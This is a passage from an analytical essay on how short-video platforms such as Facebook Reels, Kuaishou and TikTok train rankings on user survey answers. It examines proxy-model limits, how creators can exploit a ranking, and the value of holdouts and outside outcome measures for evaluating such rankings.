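The units of these changes are unclear because the heading of the paper's table gives them as percent, while the note below it and the text give them as percentage points. Percent is more plausible, since the number of sessions per user is not a percentage and can't change by percentage points. Few users ever press buttons like "not interested", so the rate of presses may also have been too low to fall by 2.6 percentage points.

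If the figures are percentages, users had three extra sessions for every 10,000 in the control group. Someone who opened the app ten times a day would open it one extra time in about 11 months. Even a change this small can matter to a company with billions of sessions, but the confidence interval almost reaches zero. The paper's table lists only statistically significant changes, and without knowing how many other measures the researchers tracked, readers can't judge how likely it is that some of these changes arose by chance.

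The fall in complaints is much better established, since the interval for overall negative feedback is narrow and far from zero. But the proxy model's inputs include signs of negative feedback, so a ranking that demoted videos likely to attract complaints might have reduced complaints as much without any survey. To measure what the survey answers contributed, the researchers would have needed a third group whose ranking used the same inputs but had not learned from the answers.

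The paper also doesn't report asking the two groups the survey question again, so readers can't tell whether people with the new ranking were more likely to say they would return for similar videos, the answer the proxy model predicts.

The October 2025 preprint presented the measure as a way to capture users' longer-term intentions. The conference version keeps "Long-Term User Value" in its title but limits its claims to whether users return within a short period. In it, Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results do not establish longer-run effects on value.

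### The interest survey on Facebook Reels

Meta described a similar system for Facebook Reels, the short-video feed in the Facebook app, on its engineering blog in January 2026. The underlying paper is *Improve the Personalization of Large-Scale Ranking Systems by Integrating User Survey Feedback* (Lv, Hogg and colleagues, 2025). The survey question has the same wording as the interest question in the comparison above. Engineers turned the five-point answers into yes or no, weighted them for nonresponse, and trained a small model that takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs.

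They compared it with the company's previous rule for guessing users' interests. Precision, the share of picked videos that users found interesting, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of all interesting videos that the system picked, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together, these figures imply that users found about 39% of the surveyed videos interesting, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of videos.

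| Per 1,000 answers | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos picked as interesting | 369 | 411 |
| Picked videos that users found interesting | 178 | 260 |
| Interesting videos not picked | 215 | 133 |

The new model is clearly better than the old rule, but the old rule was slightly less accurate than calling every video uninteresting, which would have been right 61% of the time. More than a third of the new model's picks are still wrong.

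In an online test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. If 39 in every 100 answers had been favourable before, a 5.4% rise would make it about 41. In this case the company surveyed users again during the test, which gives some evidence that the ranking changed their opinion of what they saw. However, Meta's blog post omits margins of error, the length of the test and response rates, and the rise in ratings could partly reflect a change in who answered.

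### Training the ranking on answers directly

In both of Meta's systems, engineers train the proxy model separately and then feed its predictions into the ranking. Li and colleagues object that such a model adapts slowly when users' answers change. Kuaishou instead trains its ranking model on behaviour and questionnaires at the same time, and updates it as new answers arrive. Behavioural data are so much more plentiful that they would normally outweigh the answers, so the engineers give the answers a small set of parameters that training on behaviour cannot alter. When a user is satisfied with one video and dissatisfied with another, a further step trains the main model to rank the first above the second.

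On past data, this model's top-ranked video satisfied the user in 47.7% of cases in one part of the app and 51.1% in another, compared with 46.9% and 48.1% for a version of the two-stage approach. In a seven-day online test, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53% in the two parts of the app, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

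These gains are modest, and the answers cover a narrower range of experience than Meta's. The questionnaire appears while the video is playing, and only after the user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so it misses the videos she rejects immediately. She also answers in the middle of the session, when impulse would most influence her judgement.

### How engagement gets back in

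A proxy model can undo much of the benefit of asking users, because its inputs come largely from engagement. Suppose users say that 65% of science clips and 45% of gossip clips were worth their time. Across all videos, they say this about 70% of the ones they finish and 40% of the ones they don't. A simple proxy model's only input is the predicted chance that a user will finish a clip, which is 50% for science and 90% for gossip. The model therefore predicts that users will find 55% of science clips worthwhile (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40%) and 67% of gossip clips. It ranks gossip first, as the engagement ranking did, even though it was trained on honest answers.

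Real proxy models have more inputs, and one that included each clip's topic could learn that people finish gossip without valuing it. It still couldn't distinguish useful videos from empty ones within a topic if both attracted the same engagement from the same people. Kuaishou's method has the same problem because its satisfaction score also builds on a description of users and videos that the main model learned from behaviour.

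Bakhshi and colleagues found that return intent shared little information with any single engagement signal, which they take as a sign that the survey adds something new. But if the answers are largely independent of engagement, a model that relies on engagement will predict them poorly. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on one platform, predictions from such models typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with users' actual answers. That accounts for 4% of the variation, but it can still be useful when there are many videos to choose from. If the relationship is linear, the top tenth of videos by prediction would have answers about 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.75 standard deviations for a perfect model.

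Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model worked better for some users and subjects than for others, such as cats compared with politics. An average figure can therefore hide a model's failure on a particular subject, such as gossip. A platform can check by surveying users about pairs of videos with the same predicted engagement. If the proxy model can't predict which video in a pair will get the better answer, it adds little to the engagement ranking.

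The errors can also spread to other models. Meta uses the Reels model's predictions as training labels for the models that find candidate videos, so those models learn to imitate predictions rather than survey answers. If the Reels model underrates a useful video, that video may never reach the final ranking, and users will have no chance to say that it was worth watching.

### Choosing a question because it predicts return

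The argument for using the return question is that it predicts next-day return. That is a good reason if the platform wants people to return, but not if it wants to know what they value on reflection. Return is an uncertain sign of value because people also come back out of habit or because their friends are there. If a platform tries ten questions and keeps the one that best predicts return, it is still selecting for the target it already had.

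At half past eleven, the woman with the short-video app could truthfully say both that she is very likely to come back for more celebrity gossip and that this clip was barely worth her time. Such answers appear to be common. The average correlation between return intent and worth was 0.69 for videos about learning, motivation or DIY, but only 0.51 for videos about celebrities, fashion and technology. In the second group, return intent was also more closely correlated with interest than with worth. The answers to the two questions therefore differ most for the kind of content where an impulse is most likely to conflict with a considered wish.

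In Meta's comparison, the interest question did not significantly improve predictions of next-day return, yet Meta says that every use of the interest model on Reels improved the company's main retention measures. Both can be true, because the comparison tested predictions of which users would return, while the Reels tests changed which videos users saw. If both are true, how well a question predicts return is a poor guide to whether ranking by it will increase return. Platforms then have less reason to choose questions by how well they predict return, even if they only want retention.

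### Optimisation and creators

A ranking favours the videos with the highest predictions, including those whose predictions are too high by mistake. Suppose 1,000 clips are equally good, and 70% of users would say they would return for more like any of them. If the model's predictions are typically off by five percentage points, the ranking will boost about 115 of the clips because errors push their predictions above the 76% threshold. Their average prediction will be 78%, so engineers who look only at predictions will think the feed has improved.

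New answers about the boosted clips would reveal the mistake, and retraining on those answers would reduce it, which is a reason to update frequently, as Kuaishou does. Creators are harder to keep up with. They benefit from a high prediction only once the platform starts to use it, and although the predictions are hidden from them, they can see which of their videos reach more people and make more like them.

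Suppose the ranking boosts 100 videos, 80 of which users would rate favourably if asked. Creators notice that clips ending with a promise of a second part do well, perhaps because the model has learned that people return to see how a story ends. They make 50 more such clips, which the ranking also boosts, but users would rate only 20 of them favourably. Precision falls from 80% to 67%, although the model and the users' tastes haven't changed.

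Cunningham and colleagues give an example of creators exploiting an engagement ranking. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost copied content that had already attracted a lot of engagement. There appears to be no comparable public evidence of creators exploiting a survey-based ranking. Creators can't easily manipulate random surveys, but they can influence the result indirectly if the proxy model takes engagement as an input.

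### Asking again after the change

The most direct way to check a proxy model is to keep surveying random users in both groups of the A/B test. Meta (on Reels) and Kuaishou both did this. At TikTok, Yu and colleagues found that their survey model reduced "inappropriate" answers by 2.06% after launch, while reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

A large platform could collect enough answers to compare groups of users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in favourable answers, it would need about 39,000 answers from each group. At one answer per 10,000 views and 90 views per user per day, about 310,000 users in each group would provide them in two weeks, assuming few people answer more than once.

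The survey should include videos that the proxy rates low as well as those it boosts. Once the ranking removes most videos with low predictions, the remaining ones have similar predictions, and the correlation between predictions and answers will drop even if the model is as good as before. A more informative check is whether users still give favourable answers to 80% of the videos for which the model predicts 80%.

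Asking the same survey question again shows whether the proxy predicts the answers, but not whether it was the right question to ask. A platform that ranks by return intent could ask some users in each group the next day whether the previous evening had been worth their time. If return intent rose but users found their evenings less worthwhile, the ranking would be improving the measure it targets while serving users' reflective preferences less well.

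### Holdouts and outcomes from outside the model

A *holdout* is a group of users who keep the old ranking after everyone else has moved to the new one. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, but may judge a team's work against a holdout over six to 12 months. The longer comparison matters because some effects reverse over time, as happened when Facebook removed many of its quality measures. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report on recommender design, calls for holdouts of at least 12 months, with published results and independent audits.

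The team that built the research news service POPROX knows of little or no published research on how long a change takes to affect users' experience, or how long the effect lasts (*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender*, 2025). POPROX surveys its readers repeatedly to follow such effects, but has had to consider paying them to answer.

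Holdouts also miss most of the effect of creators' responses to a new ranking. If creators start making more cliffhangers, people in the holdout will see more of them too, because both groups draw on the same supply of videos, and the comparison will underestimate the harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms' long experiments with chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on the people who make the content. A platform could introduce the ranking in some countries before others, choosing countries whose audiences rarely watch each other's creators, but it would have far fewer countries to compare than users.

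A test of any length needs an outcome that wasn't used in training. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends outside surveys of users' regret to check that platforms are optimising for long-term preferences. An outside researcher has less reason than the company to pick a question that makes the ranking look good. Regret has its own bias, since people may feel guilty about a good rest, but that would distort a comparison only if one ranking showed more content that makes people feel guilty.

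Facebook has run a test of this kind internally. It trained a model on how often people dismissed posts with the X in the corner, used the model's predictions in the ranking, and then checked survey answers that the model had not been trained on. According to Cunningham and colleagues, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% compared with the control group. This is better evidence than an improvement in the signal the model was trained to predict, because a model that had only learned to avoid dismissals would not necessarily have improved the ratings.

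Questions about the whole platform are harder to use. Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes change satisfaction with a platform too little to measure reliably. In 2018, a major change to Facebook's ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. The new ranking could still have affected people's evenings, and a question about last night's session would probably detect smaller changes.

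Metrics also don't capture problems that nobody thought to measure. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) found that people who build recommender systems rely heavily on quantitative metrics, and recommends regular studies with users to discover what the metrics leave out. *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (Zhang and Chen, 2016) describes a Facebook panel of over a thousand people who rated their experience every day and suggested improvements to the feed. Members of such a panel could report that the feed had filled up with unfinished stories well before anyone wrote a survey question about them.

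The platform should choose the outcome and the length of the holdout before the test begins. If it tracks twenty measures for a year and publishes only the three that improved, readers can't tell whether the ranking is better or those three improved by chance.
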